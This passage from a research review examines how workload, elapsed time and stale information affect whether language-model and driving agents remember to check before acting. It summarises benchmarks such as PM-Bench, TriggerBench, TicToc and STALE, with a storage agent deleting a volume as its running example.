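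The second comparison is more informative because the researchers made no further adjustments to the model. It used 27,676 episodes of people operating a touchscreen while driving, recorded in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. Both the people and the model took shorter glances at higher speeds and longer ones when a lane-centring system was steering. The fit was 0.97, but it was calculated from very few points, since it compares average glance lengths in three speed ranges with the system on or off. The model exaggerated the system's effect, as its glances were somewhat too long with the system on and too short with it off.

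The simulated road has no other traffic or pedestrians, and the model doesn't include noticing hazards, which limits what it can show about the longer glances away from the road with lane-centring. Those glances make sense if the only danger is drifting out of the lane, which lane-centring helps to prevent. But they also make the driver less likely to see a child run into the road, and lane-centring doesn't help with that. A software agent could learn the same habit if its training environment had a safeguard against one hazard but none against the others.

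The model is also a theory of how people behave, and Jokinen and colleagues do not claim that the behaviour is safe. In one example run, the supervisor looked away for too long and the car left the road.

### Keeping track of where attention is

An agent can divide its attention well only if it knows where it has been looking. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested how much this knowledge helps a learning agent. Attention schema theory holds that the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, to help control that attention.

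The agent plays catch on a ten-by-ten pixel grid. A ball falls from the top in ten steps, changing direction at an unpredictable moment, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom to catch it. Random noise covers the picture except inside a three-by-three spotlight, which the agent can move by one pixel per step. The agent gains half a point for each step on which the spotlight covers the ball and loses half a point otherwise. The attention schema is a second grid that shows where the spotlight is and contains no information about the ball.

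After 150,000 training games, agents with the schema scored about 3.5 out of 5 for following the ball, meaning they covered it on about 8.5 steps out of ten. Agents trained without the schema scored about 0.4, meaning they covered it on about 5.4. The spotlight always starts on the ball, so each count includes one step that required no tracking. Switching the schema off after training also made performance much worse. The results varied little among five training runs.

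The researchers argue that the agent still had the information it needed without an explicit record of the spotlight, because the spotlight shows up as a clear patch in a noisy picture and the agent could have learned to find it. They accept that an agent with a larger network or longer training might have succeeded. So the experiment shows that an explicit record makes learning much easier for a small network, but not that every agent needs one.

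For an agent that supervises jobs or storage volumes, the equivalent of the schema would be a list of when it last checked each one. Without this list, the agent can't follow the allocation rule. A language-model agent has this information only if its context includes the times of its tool calls, and even then it has to work out how long ago each check was.

### How rewards change what an agent attends to

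The designer of a learning agent can try to direct its attention through the reward. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated driving agents with the same neural network and training data but different rewards. All of them lost points for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The "minimal" agent also gained points for progress along its route and lost points for leaving it. The "complete" agent's reward added to these a penalty for near misses, which grew as the time to a possible collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

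Each agent's network receives 280 pieces of information at every step, such as the positions of nearby vehicles, points on the road and the planned route. The researchers recorded how the network's first layer distributed its attention weights among these inputs in 50 traffic scenes from a Waymo dataset, each up to eight seconds long.

The researchers were particularly interested in calm periods, when no collision was near. In 16 of the 26 scenes with enough calm driving to compare, the complete agent gave more weight to other road users than the minimal agent did. The average increase in those 16 scenes was 151%, a figure that excludes the other ten, where the difference was absent or reversed. It also includes one scene in which the share rose from 0.6% to 4.2%, a very large percentage increase because the starting share was so low. Over all 50 scenes, calm or not, other road users received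 5.6% of the complete agent's attention and 4.2% of the minimal agent's.

Attention weights add up to one, so an agent that attends more to one thing must attend less to something else. The minimal agent gave 33.5% of its attention to the planned route, and the complete agent gave it 16.4%. A third agent, with no reward for following the route, gave it 7.1%, though the researchers tested that agent in only three scenes.

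The near-miss penalty may have caused the extra attention to road users, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The complete agent's reward also included terms for comfort and for keeping to the speed limit. The attention results come from one trained network per reward, so they don't show how much two networks trained with the same reward would differ. The agents also drove differently, so they met different situations in the same scene.

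More attention did not mean safer driving in this sample. Eight of the complete agent's 50 runs ended early because it crashed or left the road, compared with none of the minimal agent's, so a high weight on other vehicles does not guarantee that the agent will avoid them. The eight failures don't show that the extra attention was harmful, though, because the two agents' accuracy was almost the same (97.4% and 97.3%) on the much larger set from which the scenes came.

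Attention weights are weak evidence of checking. The driving agent receives fresh information about nearby vehicles at every step whatever its weights are, so a higher weight doesn't obtain anything new, as in a language model. The figures are also averages over one layer, and later layers may make little use of that layer's output. Benabdelouahad and colleagues acknowledge that the weights may not reflect what causes the agent's decisions, and claim only that the reward affects how attention is distributed.

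In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an input influences a network's output. They hold that a profile of what an agent attends to doesn't alone show that the agent uses those features, and they combine such profiles with tests of behaviour. In the video game Breakout, for example, they change the colours of the bricks and see how well the agent still plays. For a driving agent, a tester could move another car into its path in the simulator and see whether it brakes. If the agent behaves the same with or without the car, it isn't using what it sees of the car, however much attention weight the car receives.

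## How a second task affects checks by language-model agents

An agent that intends to check something later has to remember to do it while working on something else. Psychologists call this prospective memory (remembering to act when a set time or event arrives) and distinguish it from retrospective memory, which is recalling what has already happened. Suppose the company tells the storage agent at 14:00 to list the volumes again before deleting any of them. The agent spends ten minutes compressing logs, then deletes vol-7 without a new listing, even though it could probably have repeated the instruction word for word if asked.

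*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a psychological account with four phases: forming an intention, retaining it, initiating it and executing it. A language-model agent retains an instruction as long as the text stays in its context. Initiation is less certain, because the agent has to recognize when the instruction applies.

The cue that reminds an agent to carry out an instruction can be time-based or event-based. "List the volumes at 14:10" has a time-based cue. To act on it, the agent has to look at a clock, which is another check it might forget. "List the volumes before deleting one" has an event-based cue. The event is the agent's own decision to delete, so the agent can't miss it the way it could miss a message arriving in an inbox it hasn't opened. However, it may not connect the decision with the instruction.

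With the figures used earlier for vol-7 at 14:10, checking first gains $8.05 on average, while deleting without checking loses $86. If an agent forgets to check more than about 8.6% of the time and deletes anyway, it would do better to leave all such volumes alone.

### Formatting rules alongside a second task

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether a second task makes language models less likely to follow an instruction. Each of 90 prompts asked for some text and set a formatting rule, such as using no commas or ending with a particular phrase. Mittal added a second task to the prompt, and a program checked whether the whole answer obeyed the rule. The table shows how often the answers did.

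| Second task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Summary of a news article | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

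Compliance fell in every case, by between 1.1 and 19.5 percentage points (2% to 21% in the abstract). Adding more work didn't always lower it further, since DeepSeek and Llama complied more often with three arithmetic problems than with one. The figures for five problems are imprecise, with a margin of about 13 points either way.

The effect depended heavily on the type of rule. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points, and that of the other two models fell by 17. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words fell in only one of six results, by 11 points. Each rule was tested on only six prompts, so the exact sizes mean little. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every word the model writes, whereas a closing phrase is due only after the model has written hundreds of words about something else. A re-check before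 a deletion is also due only after other work.

But in many of these failures, the model may not have forgotten the rule. Mittal examined 187 answers that got the second task right but broke a rule the model had obeyed without that task. Mittal classified about 90% of them as following the rule in one part of the answer but not in another. In one case, the prompt asked for a rap song that ended with "Peace!" and no further words, and then for a summary of an article. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary below it. The program counted this as a failure, but a person might well have done the same, because the prompt didn't make clear that the rule also covered the summary.

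Mittal also tried a prompt that put the rule first, under a heading marked "important", and ended with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, but this prompt also left out the original writing task, so the model had only one task. Mittal didn't test the heading, the reminder and the placement separately in this experiment. A smaller experiment, with one to five rules at once, compared prompts with and without the closing reminder. The reminder raised the share of answers that obeyed every rule by only 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points on average, and in some conditions compliance fell. So a reminder may help, but most of the recovery in the first experiment could have come from removing a task.

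A formatting rule also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 6 to 10 points and on single arithmetic problems by 3 to 11 points, but had almost no effect on trivia. The paper reports that o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy fell from 93% to 27%, but this compares one problem without the rule to three problems with the rule, so it doesn't show the effect of the rule alone. On single problems, the rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 93% to 86%.

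### A simulated week of errands

In Mittal's experiment, the model never had to look anything up. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested agents that sometimes did. They adapted Virtual Week, a test in the style of a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory in people. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it:

1. Reads a short scene, such as making breakfast.
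2. May query any of 11 hidden channels, including a clock, an inbox and an appointment portal.
3. Chooses one of three everyday activities, such as pouring coffee.
4. Selects any errands that are due now from a menu that also contains decoys.

Of the 83 errands, 57 have event-based cues and 26 have time-based ones. Fifteen become due when something changes in a hidden channel other than the clock, so the agent has to check that channel to know they are due. Some errands carry over from an earlier day, and later messages cancel or reschedule others.

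The main score, called Set-F1, combines errands done on time (TP), wrong actions (FP) and due errands left undone (FN):

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If three errands are due and the agent does two of them, it scores 80%. If it also takes one wrong action, it scores 67%.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Llama-3.3-70B, two Mistral models and three sizes of Qwen3. They ran each model in eight set-ups, six of which appear in the table. A "nudge" is a message suggesting that the agent consider checking the channels. The second-to-last column gives the share of errands done on time among those that required checking the clock. The last column gives the same share for errands that required checking another hidden channel, and combines the rates reported for each channel.

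| Set-up | Average score | Wrong actions, all models | Queries, all models | Clock errands | Other hidden errands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0% | 199 | 106 | 46% | 3% |
| With a to-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 118 | 45% | 2% |
| With nudges the agent can switch on | 65.1% | 178 | 130 | 55% | 10% |
| With a nudge every hour | 56.6% | 422 | 172 | 55% | 11% |
| With a nudge every half-hour | 57.8% | 489 | 203 | 60% | 16% |
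| Three advisers and a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 1,661 | 60% | 5% |

The abstract gives 65.1% as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent, but in the detailed results that figure is the average across all eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that set-up, the highest score of any model in any set-up. No set-up was best for every model.

Single agents rarely queried their environment, making 106 queries in 640 steps, or about one every six steps, even though 11 channels were available. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed an errand because it never opened the channel that showed a library book was ready. But querying more often wasn't enough. In the multi-agent set-up, three specialised agents suggested queries, the software ran all of them, and a coordinator chose the actions. This set-up made about 16 times as many queries as the single agents and still completed only 5% of the errands that depended on channels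 other than the clock. It also did worse on errands whose cues were in plain view.

Liu and Gabriel then replaced the coordinator with a majority vote among the three advisers, using the same query results. This raised completion of the hidden errands to 17%, so the coordinator had probably missed useful information that was already available. But the vote also produced 655 wrong actions, and some of its successes may have been luck.

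Set-F1 is too harsh a measure for an agent that only needs to re-check. In the simulated week, it counts an unnecessary action as heavily as a missed errand, but for the storage agent, a missed listing can do far more harm than an unnecessary one. Half-hourly nudges lowered the average score but produced the most queries and the best completion of hidden errands of any single-agent set-up. A company that wanted more checks might reasonably choose the nudges, provided they prompted extra listings and not extra deletions.

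### Keeping the intention outside the model

In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) moved part of the agent's work into ordinary software. Their system stores each intention as a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). Code selects the intentions that might be due, and the model judges whether events have satisfied their triggers and decides which channels to query. On the same simulated week, this raised DeepSeek-Chat's score from 67.7% to 82.9%. The agent missed none of the errands carried over from earlier days, whereas it missed 57% of them without the store.

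Six ordinary memory systems, which save notes and retrieve those that resemble the current situation, lowered DeepSeek-Chat's score to between 46.5% and 58.3%. Bei and colleagues show how this can happen with a run in which an agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two retrieval systems found the note as soon as something related came up, and the agent proposed the call too early. With one of these systems, the agent proposed the call again after the user had cancelled it.

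Bei and colleagues also built a store of pending intentions, with a separate step that compares each one with the latest observation before the agent acts. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52.2% to 76.0% and GPT-4o's from 47.8% to 70.1%. The Claude agent's gain doesn't come from the store alone, because it also received feedback from the scorer after each simulated day. When they had the system discard pending intentions at each new event, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by only about 2 points. This suggests that most of the benefit came from judging when to act rather than from preserving the intention. Both systems still rely on a model to make that judgement, unlike the gates described in "Designs that make the check happen".

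### Reminders that nobody requested

Often nobody tells an agent to check. The finance department might mention at 14:00 that it keeps last year's accounts on a detached volume, and the agent must work out for itself at 14:10 why that matters. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 1,265 conversations. In one, the user puts a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and then says that the taxi has arrived. The model should remind the user about the cello. Other conversations involve deadlines, personal rules, interrupted work and temporary changes to software, such as a disabled security check.

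Zhang's team wrote up to three versions of each conversation. In the plain version, the final message contains only the cue. In the overloaded version, the final message adds an unrelated request after the cue, such as a request for a restaurant recommendation. In the third version, somebody has already dealt with the problem, or the user's action breaks no rule, so the model should not mention it. The table gives the share of correct responses for some of the models. GPT-4o scored the responses, and its scores matched those of two human judges on 93% to 94% of a sample.

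| Model | Cue alone | Cue with a request | No reminder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 49.8% | 13.1% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

This benchmark isolates the effect of a second task better than the other two because the wording of the cue stays the same. Every model in the table did worse with the added request, by 7 to 41 points. The models that gave the most reminders also tended to give unnecessary ones.

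In conversations like the one about the cello, explicitly asking for a reminder raised GPT-4.1's score from 57.4% to 100% when the cue came alone. When the final message also contained an unrelated request, the score rose from 25.0% to only 60.2%, so the explicit instruction did not fully prevent the second request from interfering.

The models still had the information. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o direct questions about the same conversations, it answered at least 98% of them correctly, even after they had lengthened the conversations to 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Over the same range of lengths, the share of cases in which it gave the reminder unprompted fell from over 90% to below 40%. An engineer who asks an agent whether it knows the rule about listing volumes will therefore learn little about whether it will follow the rule.

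### Whether divided attention is the right description

Mittal and Zhang's team both suggest that a second task uses up some limited capacity in the model. This resembles the theory of shared attention in the previous section. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. If capacity is the limit, more computation should reduce the interference. An added request reduced GPT-5.2's reminders by 25 points when the model did no reasoning before it answered, by 9 points with medium reasoning, and by 7 with high reasoning. Mittal's finding that accuracy fell when a problem came with a formatting rule also fits.

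Longer contexts, rather than the second task itself, could explain some of the results. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a reasoning version of Qwen3 solve a competition mathematics problem before the cue arrived. The reminder rate fell from about 76% after around 3,000 tokens of reasoning to about 40% after 50,000. The model had already finished the problem, so it wasn't doing two tasks at once. But its working was still in the context, and the added length alone may have caused the drop.

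To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared runs of similar length (30,000 to 50,000 tokens). The model gave the reminder in 47.1% of the 272 runs in which it had solved the problem and 37.8% of the 143 in which it had failed. The researchers argue that failed attempts leave less spare capacity, and they call the difference statistically robust. However, a simple test of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is weak evidence. The test also assumes that the runs are independent, but they reuse the same 30 problems and 100 reminder scenarios.

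Length can't explain the whole effect, since the overloaded messages in the main experiment were only slightly longer than the plain ones. In Mittal's results, prompts and answers with a trivia question were about as long as those with a single arithmetic problem, so the two tasks can be roughly compared. Arithmetic reduced compliance more than trivia did for DeepSeek and Llama, as expected if capacity is limited, but slightly less for o4-mini.

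The models may also have followed one instruction and neglected another. When a user asks only for a restaurant recommendation, a model may treat an extra reminder as unwelcome. Zhang and colleagues changed the standing instructions on a sample of 260 tasks. Telling GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant" raised its score on overloaded messages from 19% to 65%, while telling GPT-5.2 that false alarms carried a heavy penalty lowered its score on the same messages from 92% to 57%. These changes are as large as many of the effects of a second task.

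That result doesn't rule out limited capacity, because an agent can move capacity from one task to another when its priorities change. If GPT-4o did this, its extra reminders should have made its answers to the other requests worse. Zhang and colleagues scored only the reminders, so their results don't show whether those answers got worse.

"Competing instructions" is a safer description than "divided attention" because it means only that adding one request makes the model less likely to act on another. Engineers still need to know the cause to choose a fix. If the cause is limited capacity, the agent needs fewer tasks or more computation. If it is context length, the agent needs a shorter context, and if it is unclear priorities, the agent needs clearer instructions about which task comes first.

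### From reminders to hazard checks

None of these experiments shows how often a busy agent skips a check before an irreversible action. Following a formatting rule requires no new information about the world. In TriggerBench, the model warns a person, who then decides what to do. PM-Bench comes closer, because the agent must query a channel to learn whether an errand is due. But a positive answer there is a reason to act, whereas a listing that shows vol-7 in use is a reason to hold back. PM-Bench also keeps the background activity light and constant, so it doesn't measure how heavier work affects whether agents remember errands.

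The hazard check may be easier in one way, because the storage agent's cue is its own delete command, while the agents in the simulated week had to notice changes they couldn't see. It may be harder in another, because it delays the task the agent is trying to finish. Newer models have appeared since these tests, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 shows how quickly the figures can change.

No experiment described here varies an agent's workload and counts its checks before irreversible actions, so we don't know how large the effect on hazard checks is. We also don't know whether an agent too busy to check will leave vol-7 alone, as it should, or delete it anyway.

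A direct test would be fairly simple to build in a simulated storage account. Researchers would tell an agent to list the volumes before every deletion, state clearly that this instruction applied throughout, and give it either an easy or a difficult job to do in between. They would add irrelevant text to the easy runs so that both contexts were the same length. They would then count three outcomes: deletions after a fresh listing, deletions without one, and volumes the agent left alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in checking from 90% to 80%, they would need about 200 runs with each job.

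## Whether language-model agents notice that information is out of date

If nobody has told the storage agent to list the volumes again before a deletion, it has to notice that the 14:00 listing may be out of date. Elapsed time is one clue, and news that implies a change is another. Suppose the agent reads in a message at 14:07 that a new database server has started with a 500 GB disk. If vol-7 was the only free volume of that size at 14:00, the listing is probably wrong, even though the message doesn't name vol-7.

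An agent may respond to one clue and miss the other, so researchers have mostly tested them separately.

### Judging by the clock

Cheng and colleagues called language-model agents "temporally blind" and tested the claim with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In each conversation, an assistant has already used a tool, and the user then asks something that the earlier result would answer if it still held. The assistant can answer directly or call the tool again.

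Each conversation has three versions that differ only in how long the user waits before asking the last question. The waits depend on how fast the information changes, and the table gives their approximate averages.

| Speed of change | Example | Short wait | Medium wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (29 scenarios) | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderate (25) | Hotel room availability | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
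| Fast (22) | City parking spots | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

In the parking scenario, with dialogue and votes invented here, a user asks for a spot near the station, and the tool replies that none is free. Later, the user asks again. At least five people judge each copy of the dialogue, giving 0 for a direct answer, 1 for leaning towards a direct answer, 2 for leaning towards the tool and 3 for clearly preferring the tool.

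- After three seconds, four people vote 0 and one votes 1. The average is 0.2, so the right response is to answer directly.
- After three minutes, the votes are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, for an average of 2.2. Cheng and colleagues discarded any copy that averaged between 0.5 and 2.5, because people weren't sure about it.
- After three hours, everyone votes 3, so the right response is to call the tool.

This process left 3,016 of the 5,592 copies, all of them cases that people found clear. According to the paper, people wanted the tool in 1,112 and a direct answer in 1,904. But the paper's text reverses the cut-off scores, so these two numbers may be swapped too.

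The main score gives the two groups equal weight:

score = ½ × (share of wanted calls made + share of unwanted calls avoided)

A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, and so does one that never calls it. A model that makes 70% of the wanted calls and 40% of the unwanted ones scores 65%.

Without timestamps, the three copies of a conversation look identical to the model. Most of the 18 models scored close to 50%, and the best scored just above 55%. A model might in principle estimate the time from the work it has done, but *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) gives little reason to expect this. It asked models to compare the running times of paired tasks in which the more complex-looking task wasn't necessarily slower. The models did no better than chance, and sometimes worse.

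Cheng and colleagues then added the date and time to the start of every message. OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved noticeably, but none of the 18 models scored above 65%. With timestamps, most models made more tool calls in both groups of conversations, including the group where people thought a call was pointless. The models scored about equally poorly on fast-changing and slow-changing information.

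A low score doesn't always mean a model would be dangerous. Without timestamps, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B called a tool in nearly every conversation, while the OpenAI and Qwen models usually didn't. For a tool that only reads, such as a volume listing, always calling wastes a few seconds but keeps the records safe. It would be risky with TicToc's booking tools, where another call may repeat the booking.

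The human judgements have a similar limitation. Annotators were instructed to consider how much time had passed and how quickly the information changes, but not how much harm a mistake would do. The age at which the storage agent should re-check vol-7 also depends on that harm, as explained in "When a check is worth its cost".

### Why timestamps helped so little

Cheng and colleagues found that most models did no better when told the elapsed time outright ("2 minutes passed") than when given plain timestamps, and the few that improved gained at most four percentage points. The difficulty was therefore not in subtracting one timestamp from another.

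The models seem to have ignored the time. Writing out their reasoning before responding made little or no difference to the Qwen3 models' scores. Depending on the model's size, only 1% to 3% of these reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and 9% to 16% contained any word about time. Some models also acted against their own reasoning. In 61% of its needless calls, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 had concluded in its reasoning that no call was necessary. For the three largest Qwen3 models, the figure was 4% to 8%.

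Models called tools more often in longer conversations, whether or not they had timestamps. This was still true when Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar waits, so the models may have been using the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time. If the storage agent did this and spent the ten minutes waiting for one slow compression command, it would see only one new message and might treat the 14:00 listing as fresh. If it instead ran twenty quick commands in one minute, it might treat a fresh listing as out of date.

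A one-line reminder that time was passing had almost no effect. Cheng and colleagues then wrote a longer prompt with two worked examples. In one, an assistant has measured the soil in a plant pot, and the prompt explains why the assistant should trust the reading after five minutes but measure again after four days. This prompt substantially improved o3 and o4-mini, both reasoning models, and did little for most of the other models.

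Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues used a form of direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model so that the better of two responses becomes more probable relative to the worse one. They set the required gap between the two according to the human votes:

δ = |S − 1.5|

Here S is the average vote. A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1.5 and a near tie gives almost none, so the model learns mainly from the clear cases. After one pass through conversations from 50 scenarios, all five small models (at most 8 billion parameters each) improved greatly on the 26 scenarios held out of training. The waits in those scenarios came from the same ranges as in training, so part of the improvement could come from learning roughly which waits count as long in this dataset.

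### Working out the time outside the model

An engineer can also leave less of the calculation to the model. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, multiple-choice questions about things that expire or finish. For example, the model might have to choose whether to reuse or refresh saved data that is good for 30 minutes. The right choice depends on the number of seconds elapsed, τ, which the researchers fed into the network without writing it in the text.

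They first turned τ into 31 numbers, using sines and cosines at 15 timescales and a logarithm:

χ(τ) = [sin(τ/T₁), cos(τ/T₁), …, sin(τ/T₁₅), cos(τ/T₁₅), log(1 + τ)]

At several points in the network, these numbers then changed the model's internal values h:

h′ = h + α ⊙ (γ ⊙ h + β)

The network computes γ and β from χ(τ), and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The gate α starts at zero, so time has no influence until training changes α. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only about 0.3% of all parameters.

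| Set-up | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, no elapsed time | 37% |
| Untrained model, elapsed time in the text | 37% |
| Trained model, no elapsed time | 55% |
| Trained model, elapsed time fed in separately | 93% |
| Trained model, elapsed time in the text | 99% |
| A rule written in code | 100% |

Writing the elapsed time in the text did not help the untrained model, which agrees with the weaker TicToc results. After training, ordinary text worked better than the special channel. One advantage of the channel is that misleading text from outside can't overwrite it, but the model relied on the channel even when it was wrong. When the researchers supplied the elapsed time from a different question, the model chose the action that fitted the false time in about 90% of the cases where that action was available and differed from the right one.

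The trained model also did poorly (51%) on questions purely about usage quotas, which it had seen in training only in combination with other time limits. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks, and their results support this. But the code needs a time limit to apply, and a volume listing doesn't include one, so somebody has to choose it.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, found a clearer case for calculating outside the model. In one of their simulated conversations, all in Chinese, a user books a health check for 6 May, and the agent saves notes on how to prepare. The user comes back on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The agent has no record of whether the user attended the check. It should drop the preparations and either suggest something sensible for the evening, such as rest, or ask about the appointment.

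The table shows how often each model treated the appointment as still to come, 30 or 120 days after its date.

| Model | Clock tool available | Date in the request | Clock reading supplied | Told the date had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84% | 44% | 71% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85% | 63% | 55% | 0% |
| hy3 | 19% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 96% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
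| All five | 59% | 24% | 26% | 0% |

In the last column, the software compared the two dates and notified the agent that the appointment's date had passed, which removed the error in all 189 answers. The last two columns cover 19 kinds of appointment and the other columns cover 14, but comparing only matching cases gave nearly the same result.

When a clock tool was available and the request gave no date, four of the models called the tool in 157 of 168 conversations. They also answered at least 69 of 70 direct questions about comparing dates correctly. But Su and colleagues found that models could recognize that an appointment had passed and still tell the user to prepare for it. They examined 346 answers in which the model had the current date and had written out its reasoning. The reasoning acknowledged that the appointment's date had passed in 342 of them, but 116 of those 342 answers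 still told the user to prepare. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 produced 111 of the 116.

The notes may have encouraged this error, because they included an old plan to rest "tonight" and try again "tomorrow", which a model could easily apply to the evening of 5 June. The error was no less common after a longer absence, and when the software supplied a clock reading, it rose from 18 of 93 answers after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days.

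Even when the agent was told that the date had passed, about 54% of its answers contained words associated with having completed the appointment, although nothing showed that the user had attended. The word search also caught cautious phrases, so the share that actually assumed attendance is lower. The storage agent could make a similar mistake. If it saw a note that its listing had expired, it would be wrong to conclude either that vol-7 is in use or that it is still free, because the volume's status is unknown.

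Such a note may also work less well than the one about the appointment. In the experiment with changed files described in the first section, a notice that a file had changed helped only sometimes. The model still had to find out what the file now contained, whereas the statement about the appointment gave it the one fact it needed.

### Information that carries an expiry time

Some information does come with a time limit. A cloud storage service can issue a temporary link to a file, for example, which stops working after a set period. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ContractBench*, tested how well agents handle such links and other temporary credentials in 33 tasks run on a simulated clock. If the service issues an item at time t with a lifetime τ, the agent has to use it at some time t′ for which

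t ≤ t′ < t + τ

The agent also has to pass the item on without changing any characters. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 38 models, completing 77.8% of its runs. GPT-5.2 completed 75%, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B 71% each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52%.

Of the 33 tasks, 24 test timing and exact copying together, so these scores don't measure attention to time alone. GPT-5.1 completed only 48% of its runs, well below GPT-5's rate, and most of the additional failures were copying errors.

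Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 retry 42 of its failed runs with no hint, with the correct reason for the failure, or with a wrong reason. It succeeded 8 times with the correct reason, 6 times with no hint and 5 times with a wrong reason. These differences are too small to establish much. The feedback did not help with timing failures, which Wang and colleagues suggest handling in the surrounding software, for instance by giving that software machine-readable expiry times.

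An expired link is also less serious than an outdated listing. The service rejects an expired link, so the agent loses time but does no damage, whereas nothing stops an agent with an outdated listing from deleting vol-7.

### Remarks that make an old fact false

*STALE* tests the other clue, news that implies a change. Each of its 400 scenarios has a long history of conversations between a user and an assistant. Early on, the user mentions a fact. Much later, the user says something that implies the fact is no longer true or safe to rely on, without mentioning the fact itself. Unrelated conversations fill the rest of the history.

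In half of the results, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change to one fact indirectly affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, which rules out cycling for a while even though the user doesn't mention commuting. The message about the 500 GB disk would affect the record of vol-7 in the same indirect way.

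*STALE* asks about each change in three ways. For the broken leg, the questions might be:

- **Asked directly:** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise:** Since the user cycles every day, can you draw up a maintenance plan for the bicycle?
- **Unprompted use:** Can you suggest a plan for this week's commute?

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the same fact and the second for knock-on effects.

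| System | Asked directly | False premise | Unprompted use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
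| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the models without a separate memory system. Nearly every system did worse on knock-on effects, as one would expect, since the model has to work out the connection itself.

Questions with a false premise were the hardest. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of same-fact changes when asked about them, but it accepted the outdated premise in most of the questions that assumed it. This is a risk for the storage agent because an instruction such as "delete the unused volume vol-7" assumes that the volume is still unused. A few of the test's failures are fairly harmless, though, such as giving a maintenance plan to somebody with a broken leg.

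Some of the knock-on cases also require a bolder inference than a careful agent should make. In one example, a user who used to live in Portland mentions dry heat and a scorpion in a boot. *STALE* treats this as showing that the user no longer lives there, but the user could be on holiday, so it would be sensible to ask. The storage agent can do even better by listing the volumes again. *STALE* offers no such tool, so it measures whether a model notices a change, not whether it would check for one.

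### Recognising a change and acting on it

As in the reminder experiments, a model's answers to direct questions didn't reliably predict what it did unprompted. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of same-fact changes when asked, but took only 39% into account when the question didn't point to them. Su and colleagues found the same gap in models that could identify the appointment as over when asked but still told the user to prepare for it. GPT-5.4 showed the reverse on knock-on changes, recognising only 9% when asked directly but taking 17% into account unprompted, so a model doesn't always have to answer direct questions correctly to act correctly.

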